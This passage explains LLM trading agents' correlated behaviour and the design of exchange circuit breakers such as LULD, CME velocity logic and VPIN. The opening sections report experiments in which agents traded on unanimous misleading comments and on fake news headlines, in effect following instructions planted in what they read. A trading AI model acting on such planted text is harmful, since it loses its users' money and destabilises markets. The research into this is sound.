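Ross and colleagues asked whether better models make a market safer. They split each order into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder, which responds to everything else, such as recent price trends. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains.

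The researchers gave seven LLMs the same 64 scenarios, with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. A regression on these two factors explained 48 to 58 percent of the variation between pairs, depending on the test of ability.

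The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. Ross and colleagues also accept that the remainder can include well-reasoned responses as well as errors. Two good analysts who read the same trend and the same opinions may well reach the same sensible conclusion. The result is good evidence that stronger models act more alike, but it does not show that they are wrong together more often.

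A simulated market in a single share was used to measure the effect on prices. The share's true value began at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Copies of one LLM traded alongside noise traders, which buy and sell at random, and each LLM agent received a slightly inaccurate signal of the true value. The larger the proportion of LLM agents, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only LLM agents, the average error was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. The error was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and its signal. Agreement among the agents therefore made the price more accurate as long as the signal was good.

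The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25 to 30 percent. The error now grew with the proportion of LLM agents, and in a market of only LLM agents it was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, pushed the price towards the share's true value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

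The comments in this test were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily LLMs follow instructions in what they read. Real commentary is rarely so uniform. However, a simpler experiment by Wang and Saxena had a similar result. They gave three newer models 300 shares in a company and a single unsourced report that it was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

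Without the headline, the same three models behaved differently. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just opened its position. The correlation therefore depends on the signal as well as the traders, and traders that behave differently on an ordinary day can still respond alike to a particular headline.

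### Would a mix of models help?

If copies of one model make similar errors, an obvious remedy is to use several models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using simulated markets where traders bet on which of two answers to a question is correct. The errors of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to about 1.5, and markets of any size did no better than one copy working alone.

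Across four different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, helped almost as much, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic about relying on different suppliers, because they found that sharing a company had no effect. But they compared models from the same company with models from different companies, whereas Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with a mix of models. Judging by Ross's data, an exchange or regulator would learn little by counting suppliers, but it would still matter whether 400 agents all ran on one model.

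Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour the kinds of answer that people prefer. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. This training makes a model more useful, but it also seems to make its copies less varied. The exact numbers may not apply to trading, because the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to make the same mistake.

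### Why LLM agents can herd less and still act alike

Experiments by two Federal Reserve economists seem to suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of 32 finance professionals in London, using four LLMs in place of the professionals. Traders took turns trading an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each could see the price and the earlier trades, and each had a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time.

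The LLM agents followed their own signals in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders disregard their own signal because of what others have done, made up 0 to 9 percent of the agents' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'. When the agents disregarded their signals and traded, they tended to go against the crowd. They were reluctant to follow the crowd even with explicit advice on when doing so would pay.

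This is evidence against one fear about LLM agents, that they will create a bubble by copying each other. But herding here means ignoring private information to follow others, and in the experiment each trader had its own signal. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and 400 traders each follow a separate signal that is right 70 percent of the time. About 280 of them buy and 120 sell, so together they push the price in the right direction. If all 400 have the same signal instead, there is a 30 percent chance that they all sell. In both cases, the traders act on the signals they have without copying each other.

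An agent that trusts its information is therefore safer when information is varied and more dangerous when it is not. Hansen and Lee set aside the effects of many investors using the same model, so their results do not contradict those of Ross and colleagues. In one of their variations, the models shared an error, making very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad, presumably because they had all picked up the opposite convention from human writing.

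### How much do AI agents trade today?

LLM agents already trade real money, mostly for private individuals. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. If each account sold $2,000 of shares at once, the total would be $300 million, about 7 percent of the futures sale that preceded the flash crash. Sales of that size would hardly matter if spread over the whole American stock market, but they could overwhelm the order book of a single lightly traded share. The number of accounts does not show what proportion of trading the agents carry out.

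The most detailed record comes from cryptocurrency. For three weeks in early 2026, Barton and colleagues followed 3,505 agents that traded their owners' money in 12 memecoins, tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and each made a decision about every five minutes. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, with 441 purchases in the peak minute. Only about 690 agents make a decision in any given minute, so nearly two-thirds of those deciding at the peak were buying that token.

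People also rush to buy memecoins, so that hour alone does not show that agents are worse. Barton and colleagues' count of 3,878 "sell cascades" is easy to misread, because as few as ten agents selling within ten minutes counted as a cascade, and the agents together made roughly 100 trades in an average ten minutes. The agents were usually on both sides of the market, since 93 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers. The gradual change in their portfolios is more telling, as the average overlap between two agents' holdings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the three weeks.

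The same company ran a second group of agents from June to August 2026, which traded mostly with pretend money. Its few real-money trades ranged from $14 to $2,000.

Financial authorities are taking an interest in LLM agents while the numbers are still modest. The Bank of England has warned that agents could set off a market collapse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building a simulated market in its *Project Logos*, partly to find out what makes LLM agents act alike. But Ren and colleagues point out that the US guidance on model risk for banks that took effect in April 2026 does not cover such agents.

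### Why a halt should not treat agreement as error

In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, agents with a good signal correctly sold together when the share's value fell from $120 to $90, while agents who had read the misleading comments sold together by mistake. An exchange has little information besides orders, and in an order book both cases look like a burst of sell orders from many accounts.

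A rule that halted trading whenever most orders pointed the same way would therefore block many correct price changes. After a company admits that its profits were false, nearly everyone should want to sell, and a halt would only delay the correct price, as Fama objected. The rule would also make this mistake more often as traders became better informed, because well-informed traders tend to agree.

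An exchange has a better reason to step in when orders exceed the available liquidity than when the news is in doubt. When 400 agents sell within four minutes, they can push the price well below what even true bad news justifies. A halt can give more buyers time to arrive without the exchange having to decide whether the news is true.

But a halt does not make the traders any less alike. If the same agents reread the same headline with the same model five minutes later, most will reach the same conclusion and resubmit their orders when trading restarts. The pause is useful if it brings in different traders or new information, such as a denial from the company. Some agents might use it to wait for confirmation. When Wang and Saxena showed GPT-5.6 Luna two old hoaxes, a tweet from a hacked news agency account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, it kept its shares in 318 of 324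 decisions, nearly always on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time they showed it a fake company press release.

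## What should trigger a halt?

When hundreds of traders sell at once, an exchange has to decide whether to halt trading, usually without knowing why they are selling. Its rule can produce a false alarm, halting trading when the price is moving for a good reason, such as a company's admission of fraud. It can also miss a disorderly fall, one caused by a shortage of buyers. Lowering the threshold for a halt means missing fewer disorderly falls but producing more false alarms.

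False alarms are hard to avoid because disorderly falls are rare. An American share trades for 78 five-minute periods a day, or about 19,500 a year. If two of these periods contain a disorderly fall, and a trigger detects both but also goes off by mistake in one in 1,000 of the others, it will halt trading correctly twice a year and mistakenly about 20 times. About nine in ten of its halts will then be false alarms, even though it classifies 99.9 percent of periods correctly.

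The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. An unnecessary five-minute pause in one share is a nuisance and delays the correct price, but a missed event can be much worse for the people caught in it. During the flash crash of 2010, more than 300 securities traded at prices at least 60 percent lower than moments before, according to the British Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms from a short pause in one share than from a halt of the whole market.

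### Limit Up-Limit Down

The main American rule for single shares, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), was a response to the flash crash. It combines a price band that takes effect at once with a trading pause that starts only if the problem persists. The stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, run it jointly. It began as a trial in April 2013, and the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made it permanent.

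The plan's current text, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), sets the reference price at the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. A central data processor recalculates this average continuously but replaces the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent. Each new reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds.

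The width of the band depends on the share's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, plus some heavily traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% either way | 20% either way |
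| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

Small companies' shares move more on an ordinary day, so a 5 percent band would produce many more false alarms for them. The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or less.

No venue may execute an ordinary trade outside the band. If the best sell order in the whole market is priced at the lower edge, the share enters a limit state, and the processor stops updating the band. The share leaves the limit state if every sell order at that price is filled or cancelled within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the share's main listing exchange must declare a five-minute pause on every venue. The same procedure applies to buy orders at the upper edge.

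### A $100 share under the rule

Suppose a Tier 1 share has a reference price of $100, so its band runs from $95 to $105. At 11 a.m. a fund sends a market order to sell 6,000 shares. Buyers have bid for 4,000 shares at $95 or more, 1,000 at $94, 500 at $90 and 500 at $80. Without the band, the last 500 shares would sell at $80. Because of the band, the fund sells only 4,000 shares, and its exchange displays the other 2,000 for sale at $95.

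| Time | A fall that recovers | A fall that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | 2,000 shares remain for sale at $95, and the limit state begins | 2,000 shares remain for sale at $95, and the limit state begins |
| 11:00:04 | Buyers take all 2,000, and the limit state ends | Buyers take 500, leaving 1,500 |
| 11:00:10 | The share trades at $98 | Other sellers offer 5,000 more at $95 |
| 11:00:15 | Trading continues | Sell orders remain at $95, so the listing exchange declares a pause |
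| 11:05:15 | Trading continues | The listing exchange tries to reopen trading with an auction |

In both cases, the band blocks trades in 2,000 shares at $94, $90 and $80. If the price recovers, the processor calculates a new band as soon as the limit state ends. If trades over the last five minutes averaged $99.20, the new band would run from $94.24 to $104.16.

The band deals well with speed because exchanges check each trade against it before executing. The 15-second limit state then separates a brief shortage of buyers from a lasting one. A market maker's program has ample time to return, but a person barely has time to find out what has happened. Orders from similar sellers also have time to arrive. If the 400 LLM agents in the earlier example are together selling 500 shares a second, another 7,500 shares arrive during the limit state, and a pause becomes likely.

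A shortage of buyers does not always lead to a limit state. If the best buy order is at $94 and the best sell order is at $97, nobody can trade with the buyer, but there is also no sell order at the $95 limit. The plan calls this a straddle state and lets the listing exchange decide whether to pause trading. An automatic pause would be a poor idea because straddle states are very common and mostly mean that market makers are quoting cautiously. There were more than a million in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

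### How many false alarms does the rule produce?

The same report counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so only about 11 percent of limit states led to a pause. Pausing trading as soon as a share entered a limit state could have caused up to nine times as many pauses. The true difference would be smaller, because a share can enter several limit states during one episode. Some limit states also end because sellers cancel their orders, without any buyers arriving.

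There were about 43 pauses a day, but only about 0.4 of them were in Tier 1, which covers roughly 1,000 large companies. About 17 percent of all pauses began in the first 15 minutes of trading, which make up less than 4 percent of the day. The figures do not separate pauses that followed real news from those that followed a shortage of buyers, so they don't measure how many pauses were false alarms.

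A poor reference price is one proven cause of unnecessary pauses. When a share's opening auction produced no trade, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan used to choose the first reference price in a way that triggered many of them. The exchanges then switched to the previous day's closing price. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75 percent less frequent after the change.

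LULD also treats each share separately, so a broad sell-off can start hundreds of pauses in one morning, as happened on 24 August 2015.

The exchanges have chosen to accept a greater risk of missing events that should trigger a halt at night. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), fixed price bands are due to apply between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. from 6 December 2026. Each band is based on a share's closing price and its last price at 7:45 p.m., and runs from 20 percent below the lower of the two to 20 percent above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. is $104, its band runs from $80 to $124.80. Trading inside the band continues without automatic pauses, because the exchanges expect too few orders at night for a good reopening auction. A listing exchange can halt a share at its discretion, but the share stays halted for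 the rest of the night session.

These bands would block a sale at one cent but allow a sudden fall of 19 percent. The exchanges plan to collect data and, probably in late 2027, replace these bands with ones that move during the night.

### Futures and European shares

The futures exchange CME uses several triggers at once. One of them, velocity logic, detects sudden jumps by monitoring price moves over what CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* calls "extremely small time increments". The resulting pause lasts about 2 to 10 seconds, according to Topstep Brokerage's *CME Velocity Logic*.

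CME's dynamic circuit breakers look back over a much longer period, usually an hour. Each product's price may move only a fixed amount within that period, typically a percentage of the previous day's settlement price. WealthCharts' *Understanding Velocity Locks*, a guide from a maker of charting software, gives a limit of 3.5 percent for share index futures at night, after which trading halts for two minutes.

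If such a contract settled at 7,000 yesterday, the permitted move is 245 points. If its high in the past hour was 7,050, the lower limit is 6,805. The look-back period restarts after a halt, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so if trading resumes at 6,805 and the price keeps falling, the next limit is 6,560.

European share exchanges commonly use volatility interruptions, which switch a share from continuous trading to a call auction for a few minutes. Each share has a dynamic price range around its latest trade price and a static range around its latest auction price, often from the auction that opened the day. If an incoming order would trade outside either range, the exchange starts a call auction instead of executing that trade.

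Suppose a share opened at €100 and last traded at €99, with a dynamic range of 3 percent and a static range of 8 percent. An order that would trade at €95 triggers an interruption, because that price is about 4 percent below the last trade. If the price instead slips to €92 in small steps, no step breaches the dynamic range, but any trade below €92 breaches the static range.

This design skips LULD's 15-second wait to see whether buyers return, so it is likely to interrupt more harmless falls, but an auction also gives waiting sellers a chance to meet new buyers straight away. European Union law requires venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large, rapid price move, and lets them set the exact thresholds. In the early 2010s, the London Stock Exchange's thresholds ranged from 5 to 25 percent depending on the share's liquidity, according to the Government Office for Science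 review.

### What the measuring window can detect

Every price trigger compares the current price with an earlier one, and the time between the two determines which falls it can detect. The table applies four triggers to a $100 share. The LULD band is the actual band for Tier 1, and the other widths are assumed.

| Trigger | One order would take the price from $100 to $94 | The price falls $1 a minute for 15 minutes | The price falls 3 cents a minute all day |
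|---|---|---|---|
| LULD, 5% from the five-minute average | Blocks trades below $95 | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Dynamic range, 3% from the latest trade | Interrupts trading | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Static range, 8% from the opening auction | Not triggered | Interrupts trading after about 8 minutes | Interrupts trading after about 4½ hours |
| Hourly breaker, $7 below the hour's high | Not triggered | Halts trading after about 7 minutes | Not triggered |

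A share can lose $15 in a quarter of an hour without touching its LULD band. If the price falls steadily and trades come at even intervals, the average over the last five minutes equals the price two and a half minutes ago, so a share falling by $1 a minute is only $2.50 below the average. The reference price can be up to about a dollar above that average, because it changes only in steps of at least 1 percent. The share stays inside its band, and the band moves down with it.

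If a price falls at a steady speed *v* and the trigger compares it with its average over a window of length *W*, the gap between the two is *vW*/2. A share has to fall by about 2 percent a minute to open a gap of 5 percent with a five-minute window. If the trigger compares the price with the highest price in the window instead, the gap is *vW*, so a fall of about 1 percent a minute is enough.

A longer window needs a wider threshold, because prices typically move further in more time. If price changes are random and independent, their typical size grows with the square root of time. A share that typically moves 1 percent in an hour moves about 0.13 percent in a minute and 0.017 percent in a second, so a 1 percent move that is routine over an hour would be extraordinary within a second. Real prices jump more often than this model predicts, so exchanges have to set their short-window thresholds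 wider than it suggests.

Fast traders and traders that respond alike therefore require halt triggers that measure price moves over different windows. A program that empties the order book in a millisecond causes a single large jump, which a short window catches. When 400 slow agents sell over four minutes, the price may fall in hundreds of steps, each too small to set off a trigger that measures milliseconds, so the exchange also needs a window of minutes or longer. CME combines velocity logic with an hourly breaker, which covers both cases better than either rule could alone.

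### Triggers that watch orders

A price trigger reacts only once the price has moved or is about to. Watching orders might give an earlier warning, since buyers often leave the market before a crash.

The simplest candidate is depth, the quantity of orders waiting near the current price. On 6 May 2010, waiting orders to buy E-mini futures had fallen by more than half by early afternoon, and to about 1 percent of the morning's level just before trading paused. A trigger set at half the morning's depth would have gone off before the crash began. But market makers also withdraw orders before scheduled news, so this trigger would produce many false alarms. A trigger set at 1 percent would avoid most of them, but on 6 May it would have gone off at about the same time as the CME price trigger that paused trading.

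Depth can also mislead because spoofers place orders they don't intend to execute. These orders make a thin book look full, and a spoofer who cancels them all at once could trigger a halt to their own advantage.

Cancellations are too common for a halt trigger to count them all. On an average day in May 2010, new and cancelled orders changed the best E-mini prices or the quantities offered at them about 2.65 million times, compared with about 790,000 times for trades (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O’Hara, 2012, *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*). A market maker that moves its price by one cent cancels one order and enters another, so an exchange would have to count only the cancelled orders that were not replaced.

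Order imbalance, the difference between buying and selling interest, is hard to measure because large investors rarely display everything they want to sell. The fund that sold 75,000 E-minis during the flash crash split the sale into small orders, so nobody could have learned its full size from the order book.

Comparing the sell orders that have arrived with the buy orders that are left is more informative. In the first section's example, the pension fund's sale used up a third of the buy orders while market makers were present, and 91 percent after they had left. LULD's limit state is a crude test of this kind, because it checks whether buyers can absorb all the sell orders at the edge of the band within 15 seconds.

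### VPIN and the warning of 2010

The best-known order-based measure is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. Easley and colleagues designed it to detect what they call toxic order flow, in which market makers keep trading with better-informed traders and may not realise they are losing money.

VPIN measures time in trades instead of minutes. It divides trading into buckets that each contain the same volume *V*, then estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers. For a bucket numbered *τ*, these amounts are *V*<sub>*τ*</sub><sup>B</sup> and *V*<sub>*τ*</sub><sup>S</sup>. Over the last *n* buckets:

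VPIN = Σ |*V*<sub>*τ*</sub><sup>S</sup> − *V*<sub>*τ*</sub><sup>B</sup>| / (*nV*), summed from *τ* = 1 to *n*

If three buckets of 1,000 contracts have imbalances of 200, 400 and 600, VPIN is 1,200/3,000, or 0.4. A value of 0 means buying and selling were equal in every bucket, and 1 means every bucket was entirely one-sided. The researchers used 50 buckets, each holding a fiftieth of an average day's volume, so the measure updates faster when trading speeds up. On 6 May 2010 it updated 137 times instead of the usual 50.

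Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so calculating the measure requires an estimate of which of them started the trade. Easley and colleagues infer this from the price change over each minute. If the price did not change, they split the minute's volume equally between buying and selling. If the price fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount for a minute, they count 84 percent of the volume as selling.

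Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara report that VPIN reached an extreme level at least two hours before the flash crash, and suggest that regulators could use it to halt or slow trading before a crash. The three had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in it. López de Prado told reporters that VPIN would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker", a remark that Andersen and Bondarenko later quoted in *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*.

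However, the threshold for "extreme" was the 90th percentile, which a tenth of all readings exceed by definition. That threshold may help a market maker decide how cautiously to quote, but an exchange could not halt trading that often.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN with E-mini trades from January 2008 onwards. An earlier version of the measure counts a whole minute's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. Just before the crash, this version stood at about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or about once a month. It reached its record only after the crash was over. The newer version had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. An exchange that halted trading at either level would have done so dozens of times before the crash.

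Their deeper objection is that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if the balance of buying and selling stays the same. In their example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts trades over six minutes, with 500 counted as buying and 500 as selling. The same trades then happen faster and fall into fewer minutes.

| Trading speed | Minutes needed to fill the bucket | Measured imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
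| 2 times | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 2 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2, the second only partly used | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 2, the second only partly used | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 1 | 1 |

At six times the original speed, all the trades fall into one minute, so the method counts them all as buying or all as selling. Andersen and Bondarenko removed this effect by grouping trades by volume instead of by minute. Their measure rose before the crash but did not reach extreme values, and over the whole period it tended to be lower when prices were more volatile.

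Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) wrote in their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that they did not advocate the method their critics had attacked. Their complaint is reasonable for the earlier version, which they had since replaced. But Andersen and Bondarenko reached similar conclusions about the newer version, to which the count of 49 days applies.

The critics have the better argument about halts. VPIN was high before the crash, but it was high too often to justify stopping the market. Even a reliable warning two hours ahead would be a poor trigger for a halt, because a five-minute pause at 12:30 p.m. would have ended long before the crash began. An exchange could make better use of such a warning by narrowing its price bands for the afternoon.

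### Could similarity itself be a trigger?

An exchange could also try to measure how alike its traders are. Suppose 400 accounts trade a share in one minute, each equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, about 200 will sell, with a standard deviation of 10. More than 230 sellers would be very unusual, and 300 would be almost impossible without a common cause.

Traders are never fully independent, so the exchange would have to learn from past data how much agreement is normal for that share at that time of day. It would also need information it mostly lacks.

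| Information | Why the exchange needs it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner behind each order | To tell 400 traders from one fund with 400 accounts | Brokers, and European venues in coded form |
| Orders on other venues | To detect selling spread across the market | Each venue for its own orders |
| The model, version and prompt behind each order | To tell shared software from a shared opinion | The agent's owner or the company that supplies it |
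| The news or data the program used | To find out whether everyone relied on one source | The agent's owner or the company that supplies it |

European venues already record, for many orders, a code that identifies the person or algorithm responsible. But each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms that use the same LLM will have different codes for it. After the flash crash, regulators had account records for every E-mini trade, but they spent months working through them, and a trigger would need the same information within seconds.

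Traders who knew about such a trigger could evade it by splitting orders between accounts or adding random delays. Splitting orders would only make the measurement less accurate, but the delays would do some good by giving buyers more time to arrive.

Traders often act alike for good reason, so even with perfect data on their similarity, it would be safer to halt trading only when buyers are also scarce. But measuring similarity then adds little, because correlated orders make the imbalance between selling and market depth much larger, and an exchange can detect that without knowing who sent the orders or which model they used.

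Similarity data would be more useful where the selling is spread over many shares, as it was when quantitative funds closed their overlapping positions in August 2007. A trigger that monitors one share at a time could easily miss this, whatever the length of its window. To detect it, someone would have to compare the funds' holdings across the whole market, preferably before any of them had to sell.

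## Do traders rush to sell before a halt they can foresee?

A trigger can also change how people trade before it goes off. If everyone knows that trading will stop after a 5 percent fall, a fund that has to sell today may sell right away once the price is down 4.5 percent, and its sale brings the halt closer. The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders fear losing the chance to trade.

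### Who sells early, and why

The standard argument comes from Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). His model has two trading periods and traders who must sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as a fund's investors asking for their money back. These traders normally split their sales between the periods, because smaller sales move the price less. If a halt might prevent trading in the second period, they sell more in the first.

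Suppose a fund must sell 2,000 shares, and every 1,000 it sells push the price down by $1. If it sells 1,000 now and the rest an hour later, after new buyers have brought the price back up, it loses an average of 50 cents a share, or $1,000 in total. If it sells all 2,000 at once, the price falls by $2 and the fund loses an average of $1 a share, or $2,000. Waiting therefore saves $1,000 if trading stays open. If a halt before the second sale would leave the fund $4,000 worse off than if trading had stayed open, it should sell everything now once the chance of a halt exceeds 25 percent.

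The price then falls by $2 instead of $1, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell quickly. Nobody in this example has panicked or received bad news about the company.

### A model in which nobody has to sell

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect even when no trader is under pressure to sell. In their model, two groups of investors trade one stock for a day and disagree about how fast its eventual payout will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could with their own money, and adjust their holdings continuously as news arrives. If the price falls 5 percent from where it started, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

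An investor who has borrowed money can normally stay solvent by selling a little each time the price falls. The investor can't do this while the market is closed, so more bad news could leave them insolvent. Optimistic investors therefore won't hold stock bought with borrowed money through a closure. Pessimistic investors have to buy the stock that the optimists sell, and they will put all their wealth into it only at a price that matches their gloomier view.

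Let *S*<sub>O</sub> be the price if everyone shared the optimists' view, *S*<sub>P</sub> the price if everyone shared the pessimists' view, and *w* the optimists' share of total wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price is a weighted average:

*S* = 1 / (*w*/*S*<sub>O</sub> + (1 − *w*)/*S*<sub>P</sub>)

If *S*<sub>O</sub> is $100, *S*<sub>P</sub> is $98.50 and the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth, the price is $99.85. But when trading halts, the price must equal *S*<sub>P</sub>, or $98.50, even though the pessimists have only 10 percent of the wealth.

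Investors expect this drop, so the price starts to fall before it reaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a closure is more likely. Chen and his co-authors calculated that if daily price moves are typically 3 percent, volatility near the threshold would double to 6 percent early in the day. Late in the day it would rise only to 4.5 percent, because a closure would then be short.

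The threshold also makes a halt more likely. An exchange that studies price falls from a period without a circuit breaker will therefore underestimate how often a new breaker will stop trading, and may set the threshold too tight. The breaker makes the very largest daily price swings rarer but moderately large ones more common.

The model leaves out faulty programs, panic and shortages of market makers, which are most of the reasons for having a halt. It also assumes that the two groups' growth forecasts differ by 2 percentage points for a single day. That is a large gap, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

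### Four days in China

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015, according to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. China responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 percent move in either direction from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. From 2:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the close, a 5 percent move also ended trading for the day. The exchanges had first proposed a 30-minute halt but shortened it after investors objected, the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2015) reported.

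The first trading day under the rule was 4 January. Figures that morning showed that manufacturing had shrunk for a fifth month, and investors expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to end that week, according to the Taipei Times (2016).

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
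| Trading time, out of a normal 4 hours | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The times for 4 January are from Jian and colleagues, though some news reports give times one minute later. The times for 7 January are from the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX)'s *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) and a second HKEX notice with the same title.

Tang (2016) reported in Wen Hui Bao that some trades still went through after each halt was triggered on 7 January, until 9:43:02 and 9:59:09, because calculating the index and stopping the trading systems took time. The index was down 5.38 percent when trading first stopped and 7.21 percent when the market closed.

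On 5 January the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule, arguing that it had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed time to adapt (Science and Technology Daily, 2016). It suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January. Its spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). The commission itself referred to a "magnet effect" (Shine, *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*).

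The evidence for a magnet effect is stronger at the 7 percent threshold than at the 5 percent one. On 4 January the index spent most of the morning about 4 percent down without falling further. After the halt, it went from 5 to 7 percent down in six minutes. Analysts at the bank UBS, as summarised by the financial news site cnYES (2016), calculated that those six minutes accounted for 11 percent of the day's turnover in CSI 300 shares, though they were only about 4 percent of its trading time. Some of this turnover must have come from orders that built up during the halt. But turnover peaked in the last minute before the market closed, which looks more like traders rushing to sell while they still could.

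Jian and colleagues tested for the effect with second-by-second prices of CSI 300 futures. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. A further price fall did not become more likely, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. In a comparison period without a circuit breaker, when the index moved far enough that the rule would have stopped trading, jumps were not significantly linked to the distance to the threshold.

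They also found that traders were in more of a hurry to trade when the market was near a threshold, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. This fits Subrahmanyam's account of sellers who bring their trades forward. But the market reached a threshold on only two days, so these results depend heavily on two unusual sessions.

### Evidence from America and Europe

In the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) studied how trading changes as the market approaches a threshold, because it rarely reaches one. They used trades in E-mini futures to measure how far the American market was from its next threshold at each moment between 2013 and 2020. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, which matches their model's predictions. Vereckey adds that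 the rise in volatility accelerated as the distance approached zero.

However, the market gets closer to a threshold only by falling, and markets usually become more volatile after a fall whether or not they have a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the threshold is harder to explain this way, but the market came that close on very few days.

The exchanges and FINRA studied the four American halts of March 2020 with advice from large trading firms. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found no support for the idea that traders rush to sell as the market nears the 7 or 13 percent declines that trigger halts, which is known as a magnet effect. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell by 6.07 percent and then turned back. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13 percent. Its lows on those days were 8.01 to 12.18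 percent below the previous close.

This is good evidence that the 13 percent threshold did not pull the index down, but weaker evidence about the 7 percent threshold. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight losses, so traders had hardly any time to sell ahead of them. Only the halt on 18 March followed a slower slide, which lasted about two hours. Shortly before that halt, the number of shares offered or sought at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of stocks, so the order book was not emptying.

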